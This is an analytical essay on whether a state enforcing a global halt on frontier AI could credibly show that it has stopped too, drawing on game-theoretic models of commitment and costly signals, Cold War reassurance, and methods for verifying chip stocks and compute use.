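# Can a state that enforces a global halt on frontier AI prove that it has stopped too?

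## A state that polices the halt and must also obey it

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time, and the work that would produce more capable ones. A halt is a worldwide ban on training or researching AI systems beyond an agreed level of capability or computing power. Both the halt and the idea that one state might enforce it are only proposals.

A global halt on frontier AI needs someone to detect and stop violations. The state that does this, or that leads a coalition doing it, is the enforcing power, or enforcer. The halt binds the enforcer too. Abstention means that the enforcer does no frontier training or research and makes no hidden preparations for either. A secret programme is frontier AI work that the enforcer does covertly, in breach of the halt. A rival is a state subject to the halt that would lose most if the enforcer cheated. It sees the enforcer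 shut down everyone else's projects and has to judge whether the enforcer has also shut down its own.

### What a halt would forbid

Training a frontier system takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Both the chips and the calculations done on them are called compute. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it uses, which gives a state enforcing a ban a quantity it can count.

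The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Some existing models exceed the upper limit. The paper estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. People could keep using those models but not train others on that scale. The limits are deliberately low because nobody knows how much training it takes to produce a dangerous system.

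A limit on training would not be enough by itself, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and research that makes cheating harder to detect, such as methods for spreading one training run over many small sites. They would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (a common Nvidia AI chip) outside a monitored facility. That many chips cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect a well-funded university laboratory but not a household.

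People who want a global halt mostly fear superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) expect developers to build it before anyone knows how to control its goals, and they regard human extinction as the default result. They also warn of misuse by terrorists, war between great powers and permanent authoritarian rule. Their proposed halt would last until researchers had solved the safety problems, which might take decades.

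Many experts do not share that estimate. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task, but most put the chance lower. Scher and colleagues accept that a halt would mean forgoing useful capabilities, burdening industry and creating some openings for authoritarian control. They argue that even a 10% risk of extinction would justify a halt despite these drawbacks.

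Interest in slowing AI has spread beyond the groups that first called for it. The Australian Institute of International Affairs, in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, notes that technology executives, security officials and religious leaders now ask whether humanity can pause AI. It mentions the AI company Anthropic, which has argued that laboratories and governments may need to agree in advance on mechanisms to slow or halt development.

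### Who would enforce it

A halt has to cover the whole world because one holdout can defeat it. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. These are rough guesses, but the reasoning does not depend on the exact figures.

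Few states have the means to find and stop a holdout. The enforcer has to locate chips and data centres in other countries, using satellites, intercepted communications and informants, and then cut off supplies. As a last resort, it has to disable a facility by cyberattack or military force, which MIRI's draft would permit when other methods fail. The United States also has an advantage in the supply chain. According to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, some steps in making advanced chips each depend on a single company, and most of these companies are in countries traditionally allied with the United States. A proposal for an enforced halt can therefore easily end up giving the job to one state.

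There are three main ways to arrange this, and they leave the rival in different positions.

#### A single state enforces alone

Here, the enforcer acts without asking anyone's permission and has not promised anyone access to its own laboratories. Barnett and Scher describe one way this could happen. The US government runs a national project that races ahead of every other country and gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it impose its will on all others and keep that position. It uses the advantage to suppress competing projects. At some point it may decide that further development is too dangerous and start enforcing a halt instead.

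Barnett and Scher call the strategy reckless and do not endorse it. The advantage may also be unattainable. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that the leading state would have to reduce the harm from a retaliatory attack to a level it could bear, which depends on a series of demanding technical conditions. Still, a state could police others with much less than total dominance, although the build-up might provoke rivals to race or to attack. Rivals would then face an enforcer that had led the field until it said it had stopped, and they would have only the evidence of its abstention that it chose to give them.

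#### A coalition includes the main rival

Scher and colleagues prefer a coalition led by the United States and China, which MIRI expects to grow out of talks between the two. Each would use its own intelligence services to check on the other, so each would be both enforcer and rival. They think this coalition could bring nearly all other states into the agreement, or suppress AI development outside it. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, also from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, describes a larger hypothetical group that adds Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, and doubts that any holdout would want to challenge it.

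Mutual checking reassures the two leaders more than it reassures other countries, which have to trust that the leaders would expose each other's violations and not agree to overlook them.

#### An international body enforces

*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) proposes an international body that would monitor AI development, enforce bans on large training runs and restrict research. Such a body could apply the same inspection rules to every member, but it would have few satellites and no armed forces except those its members lent it. If one member supplied most of them, that member would be the enforcer in practice, and the others would still want to know what AI work it was doing at home. The body would also need monitoring if it held large stocks of chips or advanced models itself.

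Advocates of a ban disagree about how far one state should go before others join. The campaign group ControlAI wants a global prohibition on superintelligence, but in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* it opposes a US ban on new data centres, which it regards as unilateral disarmament. It prefers conditional agreements under which no country has to stop alone. An essay in the magazine Persuasion asks the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and adopt a policy of preventing it elsewhere, while working with other countries towards an agreement. A government that followed the essay's advice would have to obey the ban from the start while enforcing it on others.

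### What the enforcer has to show

A rival that wants to check the enforcer's abstention has to look into three separate claims:

- the enforcer has no secret programme now;
- it keeps no hidden means of restarting quickly;
- it will not start a secret programme later.

Whether a secret programme exists now is a question of fact, and the evidence lies in buildings, chips, electricity use and what researchers do at work. A rival can settle the question by finding a hidden data centre. The absence of a programme is hard to prove, because a rival that finds nothing knows only that there is nothing in the places where it looked.

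An enforcer could close every frontier project and still have what it needs to restart, including a warehouse of chips, unpublished training methods, a team that knows how to use them, and saved copies of its best models' weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves). An inspector who looked only for training runs would find nothing wrong. The enforcer also has a reason that other states lack for keeping some of these resources. It needs enforcement AI, the systems it uses to watch for violations and act against them, and the chips to run those systems.

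Barnett and Scher use the term "breakout time" for the time a dangerous project would need to succeed once work began in earnest, and suggest dismantling the chip supply chain as one way to lengthen it. They also warn that if algorithms keep improving, more of the world's existing hardware will become sufficient for dangerous work. A stock of chips that looks harmless in the first year of a halt might therefore be dangerous by the tenth.

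No inspection can show that the enforcer will never resume frontier AI development, because inspectors can't examine future actions. Its promise not to resume is a commitment, which Patell and Guest define as a pledge to carry out, or not carry out, an action in the future. A commitment is credible if others believe the state will keep it. For game theorists, that belief must rest on the state either having an interest in keeping the promise when the time comes or being unable to break it. A halt that lasts for decades has to hold through many changes of government. Barnett and Scher say it would need to withstand domestic politics better than the JCPOA, the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, which the United States left three years later under a new president.

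The shorter the enforcer's breakout time, the more its rivals have to rely on its promise about its future conduct. Suppose the enforcer would need three years to build a dangerous system from where it stands, and its rivals would notice the attempt within six months. They would have at least two and a half years to respond, so they would not have to rely much on the promise. If the enforcer needed only three months, it could finish before anyone noticed, and its rivals would have little except the promise to rely on.

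### Why stopping is not enough

Suppose the enforcer really has stopped. A rival cannot see this directly and acts on its own estimate. Let *p* be the probability that the rival gives to a secret programme. Let *L* be the loss that hidden work of its own would spare the rival if the programme exists, and *C* the expected cost of that hidden work, including the chance that the enforcer finds and punishes it. In this simple model, hiding work pays when

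*p* × *L* > *C*.

If *L* is fifty times *C*, the rival has reason to hide work once *p* exceeds 2%. This threshold doesn't depend on what the enforcer actually does, so an enforcer that has stopped but isn't believed gives its rivals the same reason to cheat as one with a secret programme. If they do cheat, the halt fails even though the enforcer kept to it.

Patell and Guest reach a similar conclusion about a different promise. They discuss a United States that has acquired powerful AI and wants to assure other nations that it will not use it to threaten their survival. They argue that a rival's fear can have serious consequences even if a decisive strategic advantage turns out to be technically impossible. They also cite Chinese military researchers who mistook AlphaGo, a Go-playing program built by the private company DeepMind, for an extension of American state power. If rivals see companies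 this way, an enforcer could close every government project and still fail to reassure them while its private laboratories stayed open.

The model leaves out the danger that a rival's hidden project would pose to the rival itself. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* stresses this danger, arguing that leaders who understood that building superintelligence would kill them and their families would sincerely keep a treaty and help enforce it. In the model, *L* would shrink, since hidden work would protect nobody, and *p* would fall, since the enforcer would have no motive to cheat. The book also says that governments are most likely to break a ban if they see superintelligence as a strategic asset. A rival therefore has to know how the enforcer's leaders see superintelligence, which it cannot inspect.

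Patell and Guest argue, however, that a state may only have to make its adversaries somewhat more confident to keep them from extreme action, because they are also unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible and whether anyone is about to gain one. For a halt, this would mean bringing *p* below the point at which hidden work is worthwhile. How low that point is depends on what the rival thinks it could lose, and a weak state facing a dominant enforcer may think it could lose everything.

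### The rival AI deployment problem

The researcher Haydn Belfield calls a more general version of this difficulty the "rival AI deployment problem". A state has highly convincing evidence that a competitor will probably (over 75%) be able to deploy advanced AI within two years, and it fears for its values or interests. It can accept the deployment, seek an agreement on when and how it will happen, or threaten coercion, from sanctions and sabotage up to military strikes. Acceptance leaves the competitor free to choose its own safety precautions and aims, and coercion may escalate into war, so Belfield concludes that an agreement might be the least bad choice.

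An agreement helps only if the other side can be sure that the deploying state is keeping to it, and Belfield doubts that states would take this on trust. He suggests that a state could open its training data to others, give notice of large training runs, or install controls that require two governments' consent before a computation begins. Inspectors could also visit data centres and interview researchers. He leaves open whether these measures together would solve what he calls the credible commitment problem, and asks for significantly more research.

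Belfield assumes, for the sake of the analysis, that each state knows with high confidence how far the other's programme has advanced. He admits that governments have often been wrong about this, and gives the example of the Soviet biological weapons programme, which Western intelligence failed to discover in the 1970s and 1980s. A rival under a halt could not make the same assumption, because the enforcer says it has no programme and the rival does not know whether that is true.

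## Why the enforcer's promise is hard to believe

A rival could know exactly what the enforcer is doing today and still have good reason to doubt what it will do in five years. Political scientists have studied such doubts mainly as a cause of war. Their work explains why even an honest enforcer may struggle to convince anyone that it will keep its promise.

### The commitment problem

War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so some peaceful settlement would usually leave both better off. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) gives two broad reasons why states may fail to reach one. They may lack information about each other's strength and determination, which each side has reasons to misrepresent. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which both know of a settlement they would prefer to war, but nobody can enforce it and at least one of them will later gain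 by breaking it.

More information does not solve a commitment problem. Powell gives the example of Britain in the 1930s, which was at first unsure how far Hitler's ambitions went and made a series of concessions in the hope of satisfying him. By 1939 the British government was much surer of his aims, and it preferred war to granting them. Inspections under a halt might likewise let a rival learn a great deal about the enforcer without making the enforcer's promise any more binding.

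The problem is worst when power is about to shift quickly. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, describes a rising state that would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, and a declining state that would like to accept. Both prefer such a promise to war, but both know it will be worthless once the rising state dominates. The declining state may therefore attack while it still can.

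Powell works out how large the shift has to be. Suppose that war destroys a share *w* of what is at stake, and that the declining state's chance of winning will fall by Δ if it waits. If both states care enough about the long run, the declining state does better by fighting now when

Δ × (1 − *w*) > *w*.

If war would destroy a fifth of the stake, a rival has reason to fight when it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half the stake, no fall is large enough to justify fighting, which is somewhat reassuring about war between nuclear powers. But a rival could also respond in less destructive ways, such as hidden research, and a smaller shift in power could justify those.

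Under a halt, the enforcer could gain power by resuming work while everyone else remains stopped. Joining also weakens the rival, because the laboratories it closes and the chips it gives up were part of its bargaining power. Powell discusses concessions of this kind, such as giving up the Golan Heights, where the disputed territory is itself a source of military strength. Concessions need not lead to war if each one shifts the balance of power only slightly, but bargaining can fail if one shifts it sharply, as giving up a mountain pass might. This suggests phasing in a halt in small steps, although that would help less if AI capabilities jumped at some point.

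Powell also argues that a state may go to war because guarding against a threat year after year can cost more than trying to eliminate it. Throughout a halt that might last decades, a rival that did not trust the enforcer would have to pay for intelligence work and for staying ready to restart its own AI development.

### Four kinds of costly signal

The enforcer can say it will keep its promise, but a state that meant to cheat would say the same. To be believed, it has to give something up or put something at risk. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways of doing this. Leaders can sink costs by taking an action that is expensive at the time, such as mobilising troops. They can also tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they break their word. For example, a leader who makes a public commitment risks punishment by voters for breaking it. Fearon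 calls these later losses audience costs.

The idea of tied hands comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, explains that Schelling sought a way for the United States to make believable threats of war in defence of its interests around the world. The enforcer instead needs others to believe that it will hold back.

Patell and Guest use a longer list from the political scientist Kai Quek, which sorts costs by when a state incurs them and whether they depend on its conduct. The examples in the last column apply the list to a halt.

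| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Does payment depend on its conduct? | Possible example under a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | Compensating AI companies for closing their laboratories |
| Instalment | Later, once or repeatedly | No | Paying every year for foreign inspectors |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes: it pays only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that voters and allies would punish it for breaking |
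| Reducible | Now | Yes: it recovers the cost if it keeps the promise | A deposit in another country |

### A model of a state that promises restraint

Patell and Guest built a model to find out which of these costs would reassure an adversary. In the model, State A is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and State B could start a war to prevent it. A's "type" is what it privately wants. An aggressive A would gain *V_D* by using the advantage to dominate B, while a restrained A would gain nothing. B cannot see A's type, but it starts with a prior probability that A is restrained.

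The game has three stages:

1. A chooses a signal of size *m*, which is also what the signal costs. A pays at once for a sunk cost. If it ties its hands, it pays only for breaking its word.
2. B sees the signal and decides whether to attack. War costs each side *c* and ends the game.
3. If B has held back, A gains the advantage and decides whether to use it. If A uses it, B loses *V_B*, which is larger than *c*. If A does not, neither side gains or loses anything further.

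B therefore prefers peace to war and war to domination. It would like to attack an aggressive A and leave a restrained A alone.

#### Why sunk costs do not reveal the type

B could tell a restrained state from an aggressive one if only the restrained state were willing to incur a sunk cost. Game theorists call this outcome a separating equilibrium. Suppose that one exists, so that B attacks any state that does not incur the cost.

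A restrained state that pays ends up with −*m*. If it does not pay, B attacks and the state ends up with −*c*, so it is willing to pay as long as *m* is no more than *c*.

An aggressive state that pays can wait for its advantage, use it, and end up with *V_D* − *m*. If it does not pay, it also gets −*c*. It will refuse to pay only if *m* is at least *V_D* + *c*.

No value of *m* can be both below *c* and above *V_D* + *c*. With *c* = 20 and *V_D* = 100, the restrained state would spend up to 20 to avoid a war and the aggressive state up to 120. The aggressive state has more to gain from B's inaction, so it can match anything the restrained state would spend. Instalment costs fail for the same reason, since A incurs them whatever it does with its advantage.

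#### Why tied hands need a very large penalty

Now suppose that A pays *m* only if it uses its advantage. An aggressive A would get *V_D* − *m* from domination and zero from holding back, so it holds back if

*m* ≥ *V_D*.

Both types can then give the same pledge. B still does not know which type it is facing, but it need not attack, because neither type would gain by breaking the pledge. With *V_D* = 100, a penalty of 90 would not be enough. An aggressive state would give the pledge, wait until it had the advantage and then break it, because it would gain more than it lost. Patell and Guest find that reducible costs have to meet the same threshold.

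They also find a case in which tied hands would reveal a state's type. An aggressive state might fear losing its lead so much that it would rather fight now than leave its advantage unused. If the penalty were at least *V_D* + *c*, this state would refuse to give the pledge, and B would know that it was aggressive. But few adversaries would want to rely on an aggressive state being of this kind.

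### Power shift and type shift

The penalty for breaking the promise has to outweigh the gain in A's eyes even after A has become much stronger. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Powerful AI might make an economy grow so fast that a sum that looks enormous today would look trivial. Audience costs could shrink too. American voters may not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States benefits. Foreign governments usually punish a state in their later dealings with it, which a dominant state might no longer need.

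Audience costs would probably not vanish. Patell and Guest cite Takei (2025), who concluded from a survey experiment that audience costs can make assurances credible. They add that the United States might value its reputation enough to prefer outgrowing its adversaries peacefully to ruling over them. They doubt that this would be enough without other measures. No experiment can show how voters would behave if their country had overwhelming power, because no country has had it.

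Signals also lose value because governments change, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. The standard models assume that a state's type, meaning what it wants, stays fixed, but new leaders may want different things and existing leaders may change their minds. An adversary may even expect a government to become more aggressive as domination comes within reach. Regular diplomacy can help by giving fresh evidence of what the current leaders want, but an insincere government can give private assurances as easily as a sincere one.

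Suppose that, in the model, a restrained A may turn aggressive after it signals but before it gains the advantage. B holds back only if the chance of this is no more than *c*/*V_B*, where *c* is the cost of war. Even a sincere signal can fail this test, because B also has to judge the senders' successors.

### From restraint to abstention

Patell and Guest ask whether a state with a decisive advantage would refrain from using it. They don't consider the option of never building the systems that would give it that advantage, which is what abstention requires. Their model can be adapted to a halt, but the adaptation and the numbers that follow are not theirs.

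The enforcer takes the place of A, and the rival that of B. An aggressive enforcer is one that would run a secret programme if it expected to gain. *V_D* is what the enforcer would gain from a successful programme, *V_B* is what the rival would lose from one, and *c* is what the rival would lose by using force to stop the enforcer.

Abstention differs from restraint in two ways. An enforcer that starts to cheat does not yet have its decisive advantage, so others can still punish it if they find out in time. This eases the power shift problem. But cheating on abstention is harder to detect, because a state can run an AI programme in secret, whereas it dominates others openly. The threat of punishment deters the enforcer only to the extent that it expects to be caught.

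#### How much risk a rival will tolerate

Let *q* be the chance, in the rival's judgement, that the enforcer will run a secret programme and succeed. The rival puts up with this risk, and does not go to war, as long as

*q* × *V_B* ≤ *c*.

With *V_B* = 100 and *c* = 20, *q* can be at most 0.2. If the rival thought defeat by a successful programme would be fifty times as bad as war, the limit would fall to 0.02.

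Over a halt that lasts for decades, the risk of cheating can exceed the limit even if each government seems fairly trustworthy. Suppose each new government has a 5% chance of being willing to cheat, and any government that cheats will succeed. The chance that at least one cheats is about 19% after four governments and 23% after five. A rival that can respond later may wait and judge each government as it takes office. But if it expects to be too weak to respond by then, it has to consider the risk over the whole period now.

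The rival may also cheat at a risk too low for it to consider war. If hidden work reduces the rival's payoff by 2 and would prevent the whole loss, the rival would cheat once the probability of that loss exceeded 0.02. Between 0.02 and 0.2, it would secretly break the halt but not go to war.

#### When cheating pays the enforcer

To estimate *q*, the rival has to consider the choice from the enforcer's side. Let *d* be the chance that others detect a secret programme in time to stop it, and *K* the penalty they would then impose. If nobody detects the programme, there is a chance *x* that the finished system causes a catastrophe, which would cost the enforcer *L*. Otherwise the enforcer gains *V*. What it expects from cheating is

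(1 − *d*) × [(1 − *x*)*V* − *xL*] − *dK*.

Abstaining is worth zero in this calculation, so the enforcer has a reason to cheat whenever the result is positive.

Suppose first that *V* = 100, *K* = 20, and the enforcer's leaders see no danger of catastrophe, so *x* = 0. They would expect to gain from cheating until *d* passes 0.83. To deter them, others would have to catch five out of six secret programmes, which is a lot to ask of any inspection system. A larger penalty would lower the share they would need to catch. If others could catch only half of all programmes, the penalty would have to be as large as the gain, and if only a fifth, four times as large.

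Now suppose the leaders think the system has an even chance of causing a catastrophe, which they count as ten times as bad as success would be good. With *x* = 0.5, *L* = 1000 and *d* = 0.5, the enforcer expects to lose 235 by cheating. It would expect to lose more if it were certain to escape detection, because it would then be certain to finish the system.

### The argument from shared danger

This last result supports the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that leaders who understood the danger would have no motive to cheat. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who wrote the book, think that people who expect states to defect are imagining that AI has a 95% chance of bringing its creator wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They accept that some state might be reckless enough to take that gamble, but think the real odds are far worse.

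The formula's result depends heavily on those odds. The table varies only the leaders' estimate of *x*, with *V* = 100, *K* = 20 and *L* = 1000 held fixed.

| Leaders' estimate of *x* | Expected result if nobody detects the programme | Chance of detection needed to deter them |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +100 | 83% |
| 2% | +78 | 80% |
| 5% | +45 | 69% |
| 8% | +12 | 38% |
| 10% | −10 | None |
| 50% | −450 | None |

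If leaders put the chance of disaster at 5%, they would still cheat unless they thought the chance of being caught was more than two in three. Above about 9%, they would not cheat even if nobody was watching. That threshold depends on *L*, and it falls to about 1% for leaders who consider extinction a hundred times as bad as success is good. So the argument holds for leaders who take the loss seriously and have a moderate fear of disaster, even if they don't share the book's near-certainty.

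However, the enforcer's decision depends on its leaders' own estimate, which the rival cannot see. AI researchers disagree widely about the odds, so a government could easily find respected advisers on either side of the turning point.

Suppose the rival thinks that leaders who fear a catastrophe would never cheat, and that leaders who do not fear one would always cheat and would escape detection half the time. Then *q* is at or below 0.2 only if the rival is at least 60% sure that the enforcer's leaders fear a catastrophe. It is below 0.02, the level at which hidden work becomes worthwhile, only if the rival is more than 96% sure.

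The enforcer will find it difficult to prove that its leaders fear frontier AI. They could give speeches about extinction without believing them. Strict enforcement against other states is not good evidence either, because an enforcer that wanted to dominate would also want to shut down its competitors. A rival would learn more from sacrifices that only make sense if the enforcer thinks its own programme is dangerous too.

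Yudkowsky and Soares point out that even North Korea, which broke international law to build nuclear weapons, has not used them, which suggests that leaders avoid acts they expect to be suicidal. But North Korea did build the weapons, so the comparison helps only if leaders see building a superintelligence as equivalent to launching a nuclear war rather than owning a bomb. Their book relies on a coalition of major powers to deter any state that disagrees, which is less convincing if that state leads the coalition.

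The leaders' fear could also weaken during a halt. Barnett and Scher want the halt to last until researchers have solved the safety problems, and progress on those problems would lower *x*. Leaders who put *x* at 50% in the first year might have successors who put it at 5% in the twentieth and again have a motive to cheat. If the enforcer's own scientists had made the progress in secret, the rival would not know that the estimate had changed.

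Suspicion of the rival could have the same effect. The formula treats abstaining as safe, but an enforcer that thinks the rival is secretly building a dangerous system may expect a catastrophe whether or not it abstains. *Claim*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, models this as a game between two equally capable developers. If the first to succeed immediately gains control of all other AI development, the world runs the risk only once even when both race, so joining the race adds no danger. If each developer's attempt carries its own risk, joining does add danger, and the author considers this case potentially much safer. The author did not check the results carefully, so the post is best read as an illustration.

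### Reassurance by costly steps

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, is more hopeful that states can reassure each other. He models states that do not know whether the other side is trustworthy, meaning that it prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting the other's cooperation. He finds that trustworthy states can reassure each other through costly signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for cooperation. The first signal has to be large enough that an untrustworthy state would not copy it, but small enough that a trustworthy state can survive being exploited.

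Kydd reaches a different result from Patell and Guest partly because their models make different assumptions about what happens when a state sends no signal. In Patell and Guest's model, the state's adversary attacks, so an aggressive state will accept heavy losses to look harmless. In Kydd's, the two sides go on distrusting each other, which an untrustworthy state may find quite tolerable.

A pure sunk cost is the same for aggressive and peaceful states, and it doesn't reduce what a state would gain from aggression. But an aggressive state loses more than a peaceful one by giving up weapons, because it planned to use them.

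Suppose the enforcer can dismantle most of its chips. It would lose computing worth 15, and the most it could gain by cheating would fall from 100 to 10. A restrained enforcer that values a lasting halt at 30 would dismantle the chips, for a net gain of 15. An aggressive enforcer that did the same and then cheated would end up with 10 − 15 = −5. If the alternative were continued rivalry, which it values at zero, it would refuse to dismantle them and so reveal that it was aggressive. If the alternative were a war, which it values at −20, it would dismantle them. Even then the rival would be safer, because a modest penalty could now outweigh the remaining gain from cheating. Patell and Guest use the term foreclosure guarantee for an act that goes further and makes the forbidden conduct very difficult or impossible.

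Kydd applies his theory to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. *The End of the Cold War* lists Gorbachev's main steps, which began with unilateral arms control initiatives. He then agreed to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, withdrew from Afghanistan and announced significant cuts to Soviet conventional forces in Europe. A Soviet Union that meant to expand would have wanted to keep those missiles and troops, so giving them up was evidence that it did not mean to. Gorbachev also released dissidents from internal exile and relaxed emigration rules for Soviet Jews. These domestic reforms reassured Western governments at little risk to Soviet security, since nobody could exploit them for military advantage.

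Historians and political scientists still disagree about how much trust these steps created. *The End of the Cold War* examines whether American and Soviet leaders became confident of each other's good intentions, as optimists claim, or remained uncertain. *Trust or verification?*, by Wheeler, Baker and Considine, studies the INF Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, as a case in which leaders accepted vulnerability. If the leaders had to accept some vulnerability before they could have a verified treaty, they still needed trust as well as verification.

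Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in a laboratory experiment against the view of offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about each other, so even two benign states end up in conflict. The results support at least part of Kydd's model. Participants in an experiment can be exploited without losing much, however, so the results are better evidence about the logic of reassurance than about how a government would behave if its survival were at stake.

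Some of this should carry over to a halt. An enforcer could close one large facility, wait for a response, and then dismantle part of its chip stock, lengthening its breakout time in stages. It could also ban frontier AI at home to protect its own population. If its leaders really feared the technology, they would want that ban whatever the rival did, much as Gorbachev's domestic reforms did not depend on an American response.

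The enforcer's situation differs seriously from the Cold War, though. The United States could watch Soviet troops leave Afghanistan, whereas a rival that sees one data centre close learns little about whether another is hidden. Each superpower also kept a large nuclear arsenal throughout, so neither would have been defenceless if it had misjudged the other. A rival that misjudged the enforcer might be unable to recover. Kydd's approach requires a first step that the other side can survive misjudging, and there may be no such step once the enforcer is near a decisive advantage. This is a reason to start reassurance early in a halt, while the enforcer would still need years to restart.

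### Why an uncertain rival needs less reassurance

Patell and Guest get their most pessimistic results by assuming that the adversary is sure an advantage is coming. Real governments would probably be less sure, and they may also doubt that the United States would want to use an advantage to threaten other countries' survival. Each doubt reduces the reassurance the adversary needs to hold back from war.

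Suppose a rival sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the enforcer has a secret programme, a 50% chance that the programme would finish undetected and an 80% chance that the enforcer would use the advantage against it. Multiplying these gives a combined chance of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.1. With *V_B* = 100 and *c* = 20, the rival would not go to war, even though it thinks there is a 50% chance that the enforcer is cheating.

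Patell and Guest add that an adversary may expect any advantage to be temporary, because it hopes to catch up in AI or gain strength in some other way. A promise would then need to hold only until the balance changed. This helps less under a halt, which forbids the rival from catching up in AI.

Uncertainty also prevents war much more effectively than it prevents hidden work. In the same example, the rival would still gain from a hidden project that cost 2 and averted the whole loss. It would give up the project only if the enforcer could persuade it that the chance of a secret programme was 10% rather than 50%.

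## What evidence could show that no secret programme exists

To bring a rival's estimate of a secret programme down from 50% to 10%, the enforcer has to provide evidence that the rival can check. Verification means the procedures by which one party gains confidence that another is keeping an agreement. For abstention, a rival needs to know:

- how many AI chips the enforcer has, and where they are;
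- what those chips are doing;
- whether the enforcer has data centres that it has not declared;
- whether its researchers have stopped the work that the halt forbids.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task in a similar way. It points out that a state that wants to cheat will choose the route inspectors watch least well, so the system is only about as strong as its weakest check. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations on declared chips but only 20% of hidden data centres, a cheating enforcer would build a hidden data centre, and its rival should assume only a 20% chance of detection.

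### Counting the chips

Inspectors could look for secret data centres or track the chips that such a data centre would need. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think tracking chips is more reliable. Only a few companies make the chips. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, so a secret programme might not need a large data centre.

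The count would begin with existing chips. The enforcer would declare them, and inspectors would visit its data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. This could start immediately if the enforcer gave inspectors access. Baker and colleagues also propose that inspectors check random samples of chips at every stage from manufacture to destruction.

Inspectors can check a long list of declared chips by sampling fairly few of them. Suppose the enforcer declares 5 million chips but has secretly moved 1% of them. Inspectors who asked to see 300 chips at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If the enforcer had moved only 0.1%, which is still 5,000 chips, they would have to check about 3,000 for the same chance.

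However, sampling cannot reveal chips that the enforcer left off the list. To find those, inspectors have to compare the list with production and sales records, which are incomplete. The research group Epoch AI used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). It located facilities housing just 15% of the total, although it looked only for large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to leave about a million chips unaccounted for. If one state held them all, it could fill 100 hidden sites with 10,000 chips each.

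New chips are much easier to track than existing ones. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the special memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors at these companies could follow each chip to a monitored data centre, and governments could stop production if inspectors lost track of any. The main remaining uncertainty would be the chips made before the halt.

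Chips might eventually report their own location. A chip would exchange signals with servers around the world, and the response times would show roughly where it was. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the secret key a chip uses to identify itself could fake its location, so this method needs more secure chips than those now in use.

### Checking what declared chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the enforcer is using them for. The main approach is what researchers call compute accounting. The enforcer keeps a register of the jobs its chips have run, and inspectors check that the register is accurate and that any unrecorded chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to do this.

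| Method | What it measures | What it can miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Signed records of the code and data each chip has used | Anything on a chip whose security someone has broken | Some chips have the features, but they are probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | A sample of the data passing between chips | Encrypted data, and data that passes between chips without reaching a tap | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
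| Power meters and other sensors, with repeats of sampled jobs | The total work done, and whether declared jobs give the declared results | Small amounts of undeclared work, and faked results | Several technical problems remain unsolved |

Both sides would have to examine the devices and agree that they were not spying tools and could not easily be fooled. Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every problem they identified, but they expect that all three methods could still be evaded until much more research is done. Their study draws on published work and 18 expert interviews, and was released as a working paper before formal peer review.

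Individual researchers with small budgets have broken the security features of leading companies' chips, and manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in hardware they have already sold. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors avoid this expense because inspectors could add many of them to existing chips, but they measure a chip's activity less precisely because they do so from outside.

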